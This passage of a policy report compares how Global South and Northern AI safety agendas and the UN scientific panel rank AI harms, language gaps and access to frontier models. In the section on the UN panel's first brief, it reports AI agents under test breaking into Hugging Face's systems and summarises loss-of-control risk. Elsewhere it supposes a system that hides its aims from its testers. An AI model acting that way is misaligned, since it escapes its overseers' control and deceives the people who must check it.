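A vote helps stop the loudest person from choosing, but the result depends heavily on who votes. Fourteen of the 44 contributors came from MBZUAI and four from Microsoft Research India. Only three listed an African institution and two a Latin American one. The United Arab Emirates, where MBZUAI is based, is also far richer than most of the countries the questions are about. AI4GS avoids the issue of wealth by defining the Global South as regions, languages and cultures that mainstream AI research has neglected.

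The list includes criticism of large technology companies despite Microsoft's sponsorship. The fifth question is about the danger of an "AI oligarchy", and the twelfth is based on the assumption that the owners of the most powerful systems will mainly pursue profit and power. Microsoft may still have influenced the list in less visible ways, such as through the choice of guests.

Answering the question about measurement could improve all the other research. A randomised trial might compare patients at clinics with and without a chatbot, but the developer may have changed the model before the results arrive. Developers then fall back on numbers such as user growth, which are poor measures of health. The contributors want two things that Northern researchers need just as much: quicker surveys, and audits that outsiders can carry out with only part of a company's data.

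The language question includes a proposal to judge a system by whether people can complete a task with it, which goes beyond the safety institutes' joint test, where single answers were graded. A chatbot could write perfect Bengali and still leave a farmer unsure how much pesticide to spray. The question also covers whether researchers can build language technology entirely from speech, which would help people who cannot read.

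The labour agenda starts from the fact that more than two thirds of workers in the Global South, and over 80% in the poorest countries, have informal jobs. These jobs generally come without security, health insurance or a pension. Any study of AI and employment that relies on company payrolls would miss most of these workers.

The twelfth question, surprisingly, covers catastrophic risks, which Northern critics of the safety field tend to treat as a distraction. It cites leading experts' fears that AI could end civilisation, and considers systems that go "rogue" and cause harm their makers never intended. Most research on loss of control tries to help developers keep a system obedient, but this question is about how the people whom a system harms could limit the damage themselves after its release.

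This is a new approach to a familiar risk, but a technique that lets a village disable an exploitative app might also let a criminal disable a hospital's app. The contributors acknowledge that disruption could do harm, yet they want courses and journals to make the methods widely known. They do not explain how to do that without also teaching the methods to criminals.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

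The network's founders are:

- Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation
- the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, also in India
- the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa
- ITS Rio, a technology and society institute in Brazil
- the International Innovation Corps, a social-impact programme that began at the University of Chicago

They launched it on 20 February 2026. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that many Southern countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil society groups could fill part of the gap, because they work close to where people use AI and can notice risks that laboratory tests miss.

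The Global Center on AI Governance lists 15 member organisations, including Masakhane's language hub, Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute and the AI lab of the technology company Cognizant. Unlike the British fund's projects, the network is mainly a partnership within the South, with some Northern and corporate members.

According to Digital Watch, Aneja announced five projects for the coming year:

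1. tests of AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and the Indian data organisation Karya
2. a classification of gender harms, to support a database of incidents, with the GxD Hub and the Global Center
3. guidelines for governments that buy AI
4. better evaluation methods, beginning with AI's effects on labour markets, with ITS Rio
5. an evaluation of whether AI health information tools meet clinicians' needs

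The gender project is the obvious place to follow up Chenai Chair's warning at the launch that farm advice in a male voice might increase violence against women. The farm tool was hypothetical, but Chair then said that this had actually happened when people brought internet services to a community. Chair gave no place or date. A useful database entry would need both, along with what happened to the women and whether anyone had consulted them beforehand. With several such entries, researchers could look for a pattern and developers could test for it.

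Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the same audience that "benchmarks are not neutral", because whoever writes them decides which risks count. Thigo asked for regional branches, yearly red-teaming and a Global South AI safety report that defines safety broadly. Three months later the network announced such a report, though it may already have been planning one.

Digital Futures Lab's May newsletter, *Issue #32* (2026), describes the planned Global South AI Safety Report, which will track the spread of AI across the South and classify harms that depend on local conditions. The report will also identify gaps in existing safety frameworks and the infrastructure needed to fill them, and its findings will support advocacy. The network hopes to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India and Vukosi Marivate of the University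 of Pretoria are co-chairs.

The newsletter contains no results from the five projects. It mentions talks, workshops and a submission to the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance. The submission calls for independent testing and more attention to environmental harm and the concentration of power. The programme for gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026) shows members of the network discussing gender bias in Indian-language models in June, including how hard it is to write standard grading rules for it. Although not yet a finding, this discussion is useful preparation for the gender and language projects.

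### How their harms compare with the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, is a useful comparison from the leading AI centres. It followed an April meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and major American and Chinese universities. It divides technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Its planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is not a purely Northern document, since a Southeast Asian country hosted the meeting and Chinese scientists helped organise it.

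| Harm | RAi UK | AI for the Global South | Global South Network | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for mass harm | Absent | Catastrophe mentioned as background | Not among its projects | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Loss of control | Absent | Resistance to "rogue" systems | Not among its projects | Central |
| Failures in particular languages | Speech tools for unwritten languages | Languages, dialects and speech | Multilingual tests | No area of its own |
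| Errors in public services | Unsuitable tools, especially in online learning | Welfare, health and complaints procedures | Health tools and government purchasing | Indirect, through general reliability |
| Manipulation of information | Little | Misinformation and politics | Possibly, as part of gender harms | Partly, through tracing AI-made content |
| Labour harms | Job losses, briefly | Informal workers and data workers | Labour-market effects | Partly, through research on how societies adapt |
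| Concentration of power | Dependence on large foreign companies | Local control of AI and data | In its UN submission | No area of its own |
| Environmental cost | Data centres' electricity use | Little | In its UN submission | No area of its own |

Language failures, concentration of power and environmental impact appear as distinct concerns only in the agendas written with Southern partners. Misuse for mass harm is a research subject only in the Singapore Consensus. Loss of control appears only in the Singapore Consensus and in the twelfth question from Abu Dhabi.

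The agendas give the environment relatively little attention, even though water and climate were discussed in Abu Dhabi. AI for the Global South treats AI mainly as a tool for managing droughts and power shortages, and barely discusses how much water and electricity AI uses. RAi UK notes that one very large data centre can draw 450 megawatts, while a city in a developing country may need about 2,000.

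Emotional dependence is among the concerns that do not fit the common list. Thigo said that Kenyans often use an AI model for companionship, and Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who uses an AI companion as a therapist, wondered how anyone would notice when such use had gone too far. AI for the Global South asks how relying on AI for emotional support affects people's independence, and one of RAi UK's projects is writing a technical standard for systems that imitate empathy. But a Welsh university leads that project and much of its work is in Japan, so the concern is not unique to the South.

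The agendas may differ as much because of their briefs as because of who wrote them. RAi UK asked how poorer countries could adopt AI to meet people's needs, and the Abu Dhabi meeting was about how to increase AI's benefits for the South. The Singapore participants were looking for technical ways to make AI safe, which left little room for market power or import duties. If RAi UK had asked them how AI could help Indonesia, they would probably have mentioned languages too. Singapore's government does care about languages, since it led the safety institutes' multilingual test.

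### Selected participants and overlapping groups

The three agendas agree about languages and dependence on foreign companies, but they are not independent evidence because some of the same people and organisations were involved in more than one. Adams helped to write the RAi UK report and runs one of the network's founding organisations. The centre at IIT Madras works with RAi UK and also helped to found the network. Bali and Marivate contributed to the Abu Dhabi questions before becoming co-chairs of the network's planned report. People linked to the Gates Foundation took part in all three efforts.

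Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, and experienced people may well be right about what matters. But conveners invited most of these participants because of their existing interests, and researchers who work on African and Indian languages are likely to recommend research on those languages.

Surveying the public would reduce this problem, though it would not be easy. The Global Center on AI Governance helped run a national survey of 3,095 South Africans and found that about two thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. Many people would be guessing if asked to rank AI harms. It would probably work better to ask people what goes wrong at the clinic, the bank or the benefits office, and let researchers find out where AI is involved.

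An agenda is also only a list of intentions. People can add a topic to it without taking money or time from another, so it is a poor guide to what they would study on a limited budget. A better exercise would give each participant an imaginary £1 million to divide among the questions. Better still, a funder could promise to pay for whichever question received the most.

### Money for the questions, and the four tests

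Neither the RAi UK report nor the Abu Dhabi list includes funding for its questions, and it is unclear whether anyone has since funded a study of them. The network's project on gender harms has the most visible support, because the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is already building a similar classification with Canadian and British aid. The Global Center is a partner in both. But the Hub opened five months before the network, so the network's agenda cannot have led to the Hub's grant.

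| Test | RAi UK | AI for the Global South | Global South Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Partial: repairs and import costs, though few of the topics concern safety | Partial: community resistance to harmful AI; most other topics are familiar | Partial: gender harms from the design of AI tools; language tests extend existing work |
| Resources | Unclear: the £17 million went to earlier projects | Unclear: sponsorship for a meeting, no sum for research | Unclear: members are working on projects, but there is no public budget |
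| Control | Weak: a British programme chose the projects first | Partial: participants voted, but the hosts chose most of the voters | Pass: mostly Southern founders set the projects |
| Uptake | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, with some promising contacts |

Whether the network continues to pass the test of control depends on who eventually funds it. Abhishek Singh promised support from India's AI Mission, but Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, said there was not enough money for safety. Ravindran also noted that several similar networks were starting at about the same time, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and wondered how many the Gates Foundation would want to fund. He suggested that the networks coordinate and choose problems no country could solve alone.

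The promising contacts are with governments and companies that test AI. Aneja said that India's AI safety institute would join the network's steering committee. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton spoke at the launch and wants to extend the kind of community-led testing used in Samiksha to thousands of languages. Microsoft could use the network's tests on its own models, but Crampton did not promise that. When asked for a concrete step, Crampton named carrying out the New Delhi commitments and investing $50 billion in infrastructure across the South by the end of the decade, which Crampton called essential for large-scale testing.

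Government purchasing may be a stronger route. If health ministries refused to buy a chatbot that failed the network's tests, its developer would lose money, which would address Amir Banifatemi's complaint that unsafe AI carries no penalty. India is a large enough customer for such a rule to matter, but Malawi would probably have to buy together with its neighbours.

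## Two international scientific assessments of AI compared

The Global South Network's planned report will join two international assessments of AI that governments already have. These are the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. Both summarise published research on what AI can do and what harm it might cause, but people from the Global South have much more say over the UN panel's text. Comparing the two is therefore a rough test of whether a more geographically balanced group names different risks.

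### Who writes and who can object

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. It makes no policy recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila in Montreal provide the secretariat.

Twenty-nine governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated people to the report's Expert Advisory Panel. Ten of the 29 countries are clearly in the Global South: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Adding Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates makes 14. The United States is not among the 29.

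These advisers comment on the report but do not write it. Of its 34 writers, including Bengio, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing names an employer based outside Europe and North America. The advisers review a full draft, as do 24 senior researchers, civil society groups such as Digital Futures Lab, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers then make changes "where appropriate", and Bengio has final responsibility, so a Kenyan adviser can object to a passage but cannot block it.

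The UN panel has a more formal basis. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and the Secretary-General promised an open call for nominations, according to the United Nations (2025). The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, reports that the Assembly approved the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Members serve three-year terms as individuals and may not take instructions from governments.

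Eighteen of the UN panel's 40 members come from clearly Southern countries, eight of them African. Counting Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as Southern brings the total to 21. The Southern share of the panel is therefore between 45% and 53%, compared with between 34% and 48% of the countries that advise Bengio's team. The larger difference is that the UN panel's members are responsible for the text itself. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

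The panel lists members by country, which makes it look somewhat more Southern than listing them by workplace would. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, is a professor in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its preliminary report in about three months, after a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and nine people from UN bodies acted as rapporteurs. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so no single member has a veto. Neither co-chair has the final say that Bengio has over the other report. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, gave money or other help.

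Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want science that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The International AI Safety Report leans towards the independence of a small team, while the UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world.

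### What each leaves out in advance

Bengio and colleagues cover only the "emerging risks" of general-purpose AI, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which they dropped partly to complement the UN panel.

The UN panel's mandate is broader but excludes military AI, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons, even though some people in the South may have more to fear from armed drones than from chatbots. The panel also treats chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military as outside its mandate.

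### The risks and the space they get

The International AI Safety Report has a 51-page chapter on risks. The UN panel's preliminary report has only about 36 pages of main text, which also cover the benefits of AI and how to govern it. Page counts for the panel's report are approximate because it often discusses the same risk in several places.

| Harm | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
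|---|---|---|
| Misuse for mass harm | 14 pages, half on cyberattacks and half on biological and chemical weapons | About 2 pages, nearly all on cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | 8 pages | About 1 page |
| Failures in particular languages | No section | About 2 pages |
| Errors in public services | 5 pages on reliability in general | Short passages on health care and discrimination |
| Manipulation of information | 7 pages | 4 to 5 pages |
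| Labour harms | 5 pages on jobs | About 1 page on jobs; almost nothing on data workers |
| Concentration of power | No section | About 2 pages |
| Environmental cost | Outside its scope | Less than half a page |
| Harms outside the common list | 5 pages on scams, fraud and other criminal content; 7 on human autonomy | About 2 pages on children, AI companions and mental health |

The UN panel does cover different risks. Its section on languages includes a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", and "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in a message telling a patient that they had received intravenous antibiotics. The panel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Southern countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes.

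Much of the contrast in the table arose when Bengio's team narrowed the scope of the International AI Safety Report in 2026, so the panel's membership does not explain all of it. The 2025 edition, which Bengio also led, already covered bias and the environment, and it had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research.

After this check, the main remaining difference is the amount of attention to language, children and AI companions. Only the language material is distinctive to the South. The long passages on manipulation may partly reflect the influence of Ressa, the Filipino co-chair, who told UN News that the world faces an "information Armageddon", according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026). But Bengio and colleagues also give manipulation seven pages, so the subject could have come up without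 her.

### Loss of control, then local languages

The UN panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports. In July it listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the possible subjects. In September it published its first brief, on loss of control.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident prompted the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, Bengio explains that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had aims its makers did not intend, was capable enough to act on them and worked in a setting that let it do so. In this incident, all three conditions were present in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss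 of control, but it warns that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control more capable agents.

A panel with about half its members from the South endorsed a strong warning about loss of control, which counts against the idea that the subject interests only Northern researchers. Bengio's position as co-chair may have influenced the choice of subject, but an actual break-in gave every member a reason to take it seriously.

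The panel published its second brief in November, just before a summit on AI safety that Barbados hosted with the UN. The brief was on capacity-building, or what countries need to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the brief describes three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. According to the brief, a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Data is the most reusable part of this work and currently attracts the least investment.

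The brief's advice on testing is closer to safety research. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary, reports that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages. It also reports that test sets made with native speakers let countries check how systems perform in their own languages and contexts. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, adds that the panel advises testing models in local languages, including dialects, before public services use them.

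Including dialects could make a large difference. A hospital chatbot in Casablanca might pass every test in standard Arabic and still misunderstand a patient who writes in Darija, the Moroccan dialect. The safety institutes' joint test, which uses fairly formal text, would probably miss this. But following the advice takes money and staff, and the panel is asking poorer governments for a precaution that many richer ones do not require. According to Boechat, 83% of OECD members have a body that oversees AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

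The panel's other conclusion, that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by taking these cheaper routes, is less convincing. A government that runs its own small model depends less on a foreign company, but it is no safer from criminals who use a frontier model to attack its banks. Open models also carry the risk, which the panel described in July, that anyone can retrain them for malicious purposes and the developer can do almost nothing about it.

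### What Southern groups asked for in Geneva

The panel presents its yearly findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's first forum on how to govern AI. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs.

The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, sent its requests in April. Its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, and to work out how to suspend systems that pose unacceptable risks. It criticises earlier summits for focusing narrowly on "AI safety" and wants more attention to existing harms, such as the exploitation of data workers. It also warns of "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental AI in countries that have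 no rules against it.

The Alliance also made practical requests about participation, including visa support, travel money, materials in many languages and a say over the agenda from the start. Southern researchers have made very similar requests of development funders for decades.

On 3 July the Alliance issued five demands with another coalition. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* calls for:

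- an end to "AI extractivism", which takes labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South
- a principle from climate agreements, under which all countries share responsibility but some bear more of it than others
- action against corporate impunity
- fairer global rules on data
- investment in public computing power for the whole world

The panel's reports cover the groups' concerns unevenly:

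| Concern | Coverage by the UN panel |
|---|---|
| Conditions of data workers | Barely: data labelling is one item in a list of supply-chain stages that need more study |
| Minerals, water and energy | Brief, with a possible later brief on the environment |
| Languages and cultures that AI serves badly | Good, in both the preliminary report and the capacity-building brief |
| Violence against women | Sexual deepfakes and the targeting of women journalists |
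| Children and education | Good |
| Corporate power | Good on market concentration, brief on legal liability |
| Public computing power | Some, as part of building countries' capacity |
| Red lines and suspensions | None |
| Greater responsibility for some countries | None |

The last two rows are a poor basis for criticising the panel, because they concern political choices and the General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy. The panel's silence on data workers is harder to excuse, because Southern critics have raised the treatment of these workers for years and researchers have studied it.

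Salvaggio's (2026) criticism of the panel in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* bears on corporate impunity. The panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build and train them. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this definition will overlook those people's responsibility. The criticism of the definition is fair, but the rest of the preliminary report often discusses companies. It names the dominant suppliers of chips and chip-making machines, and notes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

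The groups probably had little influence on the preliminary report. The Alliance addressed its submission to the Dialogue, not the panel, and the joint statement appeared two days after the panel had published. The next annual report will be a better test of their influence. According to Mila, it will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel has promised to take account of the outcomes of the Geneva meeting.

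### Gaps in the literature

Both groups summarise existing research, so they tend to miss harms that nobody has studied. Suppose a panel member from Burkina Faso hears that a chatbot gives farmers dangerous advice about pesticides in Mooré, a local language. If no one has published on the problem, the member has nothing to cite. The panel could mention it as a gap in the evidence, but could not say how common it is or compare it with a well-documented risk.

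The panel's preliminary report acknowledges that evidence on the effects of AI comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economists have concentrated on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. For example, it compares a fall of about 15% in the employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, relative to others, with almost no effect on Danish workers. Neither result is much use for making policy on street traders or garment workers in Dhaka. The panel warns that policy based on such evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

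The assessment's own choice of evidence has the same slant. The figures on chatbots as therapists are from the United States, and a survey of what pupils expect from AI is European. Exceptions include an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students and studies of clinical tools in Rwanda and Kenya. The assessment includes the Tigrinya example because researchers had already tested medical translation in that language. A balanced panel can notice such work and give it more room, but only after someone has funded it.

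The panel could have more influence through its list of evidence gaps, which research funders may read. The July list has seven entries, including labour markets, the environment and the AI supply chain. It has no entry for safety in low-resource languages or for informal workers, although the panel discusses both elsewhere.

### Overlapping experts

The two assessments also share people and sources. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. When both groups stress the same risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working separately.

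Two of the panel's Southern members, Vukosi Marivate and Balaraman Ravindran, had previously helped with other Southern agendas, so the panel's interest in language may partly reflect the views of people who were already promoting the subject.

A better-controlled comparison would give two groups the same scope, page count and time, with one made up like Bengio's writing team and the other like the UN panel. If the second group still gave more space to language or data work, its membership would be the most likely reason. Both groups would still have to rely on the same lopsided literature.

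### The assessments on the four tests

| Test | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Fail: the 2026 edition dropped several broader subjects | Partial: more on language and children, all from existing research |
| Resources | Unclear: it summarises research and does not fund it | Unclear: donors support the panel, which has no mandate to fund new studies |
| Control | Weak: Southern governments nominate advisers, but a mostly Northern team writes | Pass: Southern members help to write and approve the text, within the Assembly's mandate |
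| Uptake | Unclear, with close contacts | Unclear |

The International AI Safety Report's findings have an easier path to adoption than the panel's because Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the report and several companies that build frontier models review its drafts. The panel's advice on dialects would reach the same people if the Institute added Darija or Tigrinya to its tests.

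## Where the comparison with development research fails

It is risky to apply the lessons of development partnerships to AI safety, partly because researchers can test a frontier model only if the company that owns it gives them access. A development economist who wants to study poverty in Kenya needs money, permits and interviewees, but not a company's consent. Southern members of the UN panel could help to write its reports without such access because the work required only published research.

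### Who can get at the models

At the launch of the Global South Network in Delhi, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", according to Digital Watch. The figures mostly support this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%. By Thigo's definition, China, which often counts as Southern in development research, is in the North, and France and Japan are not. Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Most of that runs existing models instead of training new ones, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), a commentary from SAIIA, a South African foreign policy institute.

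In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and allowed only selected organisations to use it. Reuters (2026) reported that these were the partners in a security programme called Project Glasswing and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of the partners that Anthropic named were large American companies.

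Many of those without access to Anthropic's Mythos model were in rich countries. By mid-May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access, Schaefer reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). The few British banks that had Mythos were mainly local arms of American lenders, according to Reuters. The head of Germany's central bank thought all institutions should have the model, Retail Banker International reported. Indian payment firms such as Razorpay and Pine Labs were also asking for it, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

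On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's more widely available model. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A researcher in Berlin lost access at the same moment as one in Nairobi. Users abroad got Fable back on 1 July.

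The gap between insiders and outsiders may grow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then get only scientific or business products built on those models. A partnership could test such a product in Swahili but could not examine the model that worries the company's own staff.

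Northern outsiders are still better placed than Southern ones. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and the EU's cybersecurity agency eventually joined the Mythos programme. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) found no African government, company or university among the programme's known members.

Researchers can also do a lot without special access. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that anyone with enough computing power can run. British and American government testers found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. That makes it a useful stand-in for closed models in some safety research, though it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few universities anywhere could run it.

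The strongest models hardly matter for many Southern topics. Zenobia Chan, writing in The Straits Times in 2026, argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that the region needs locally relevant, continuously available AI more than it needs the most capable model. A clinic in Malawi will probably use a cheap public model, which anyone can test.

DNDi also depended on a company for fexinidazole, but the company had abandoned the drug and lost little by sharing it. A frontier model is among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and sharing it can be dangerous, so DNDi's arrangement would be hard to copy.

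### Who has a duty to poorer countries

Under the OECD's rules, a government can count spending as aid only if its main aim is the development and welfare of poorer countries. British researchers who applied to the Global Challenges Research Fund therefore had to explain how their work would help those countries. AI companies and the philanthropies that fund safety research do not have to meet this requirement. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction can reasonably say that Kenyans would benefit as much as anyone else. An aid ministry could not use that argument, because work that benefits everybody equally is not mainly for poorer countries.

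Without a duty, money tends to go where the industry already is. Gorsky reports that African AI start-ups raised about $14 million in the second quarter of 2025, 0.03% of the $47.3 billion raised worldwide. That is business investment, but AI companies also do much of the safety research. According to Envoy's *Global AI Governance Must Start With Global AI Knowledge Creation*, North-South partnerships are a small fraction of AI research, and the most active collaborations, including those in AI safety, are between the United States and China.

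Governments could require foreign AI companies in developing countries to help pay for public datasets, share intellectual property and train people at local universities, as the Envoy article proposes. They would measure compliance by the number of joint publications, the number of local researchers in leading roles and the share of local data used in training. India could probably insist on such terms, but Malawi has less bargaining power.

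None of these measures covers who chose the research question. The British fund followed the aid rules, but people in Britain still chose most of its themes. ILINA in Nairobi received general support from a donor with no duty to fund anyone in Kenya, and it chooses many of its own questions. A funding duty would probably bring more money to Southern topics, but it would not by itself give Southern researchers control over them.

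### Risks that work the same way everywhere

Researchers usually study poverty where it occurs, and local people know things about it that visitors miss. An AI system that hides its aims from its testers might do so in exactly the same way in San Francisco and Nairobi, in which case a Kenyan researcher has no obvious advantage. But how a system fails is only part of a risk, which has three components:

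- mechanism: how an AI system causes harm or helps someone to cause it
- exposure: whom the harm can reach, and how much they depend on what it damages
- capacity to respond: how well people can prevent the damage, limit it and recover

Climate and disaster researchers use similar divisions. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adapts a model from the UN's climate panel that divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) leave it to other tests to measure what AI models can do, and propose ways to measure the society around them. For cyberattacks, their indicators include a country's reliance on digital services, its supply of security professionals and how widely organisations install software fixes. When they tried the framework on Australia, they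 could not find a cybersecurity index with detailed enough data. The gaps are likely to be worse in poorer countries, so local researchers would have many to fill.

AI-assisted cyberattacks work in much the same way everywhere, because neglected servers have the same weaknesses in Accra as in Ohio. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software.

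Exposure varies much more. FinDev (2026), an information service on finance for poor people, describes a July 2024 ransomware attack on one technology supplier to small banks across rural India. The attack disrupted payments at nearly 300 institutions and left customers unable to withdraw cash. An outsider looking for important targets might never think of that supplier.

Capacity to respond varies too. Gorsky cites 2023 estimates of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States, nearly 58 times as many for about one and a half times the population. Most African countries have no comprehensive national cybersecurity strategy, according to Microsoft's *How Africa could become the first line of defence*. Buying foreign protection may not help enough. Gorsky reports that imported fraud-detection tools work less well in Africa because their training data comes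 from other markets and languages.

When a clinic chatbot fails, even the mechanism of the failure can be local. Rachel Sibande's example, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, comes from Malawi.

| Part of the risk | AI-assisted cyberattack | Clinic chatbot that misses an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Mostly universal: AI finds and exploits software flaws | Partly local: the model takes a Malawian expression literally |
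| Exposure | Local: small banks that share a supplier, customers with no other way to pay | Local: women who ask the chatbot because the clinic is far away |
| Capacity to respond | Local: security staff, software fixes, backup systems | Local: a nurse who checks messages, transport to a hospital |

A laboratory with access to the best models is the obvious place to study how the cyberattack works, while people who know rural Indian banking should study the rest. The chatbot project needs Malawian speakers from the start, but once they have found the problem, an engineer anywhere can investigate why models take idioms literally.

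Work on sleeping sickness was divided in much the same way between a Swiss laboratory and African clinics. Where the research takes place is therefore a bigger difference between AI safety and poverty research than between AI safety and medicine. Partnerships can add the least in the most extreme scenarios, where everyone is exposed and no one can respond.

### North-South and Anglophone are different divisions

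The divide between North and South does not match the divide between English and other languages. Researchers in India, Kenya and Nigeria do much of their work in English, while most people in Japan and France, both Northern countries, use another language. A partnership between London and Lagos could therefore follow every principle in the Swiss guide and still test only in English.

The two divisions overlap because most low-resource languages are spoken in the South. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission pointed out in Delhi that India alone has 22 official languages and lacks benchmarks for testing models in them. A North-South partnership is therefore a reasonable way to reach neglected languages, provided someone makes language part of the project.

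A partnership aimed at language would choose the language before the countries. For Portuguese, it might include Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique. For Swahili, it might include Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with no Northern partner. Speakers would collect messages that people had agreed to share, discuss possible harms in their own language, and write the tests and grading rules in it. They would translate the results into English last, for companies and foreign researchers, whereas most multilingual tests start with translation.

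This kind of partnership could also separate the effects of language from those of the setting. Suppose midwives in Lisbon and Maputo judge the same chatbot answers, written in Portuguese, to questions about pregnancy. If both groups find an answer garbled, the model probably handles Portuguese badly. If only the midwives in Maputo reject it, perhaps because it tells a woman to call an ambulance that will not come, the answer does not suit the setting. Comparing English answers in London with Swahili answers in Nairobi could not separate the two effects, because both the language and the country differ.

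Choosing by language has its own gaps. Many Mozambicans speak another language at home, so a Portuguese-language project would represent Maputo better than the countryside. It would also miss harms to Southern users who speak English.

### Slow partnerships and fast models

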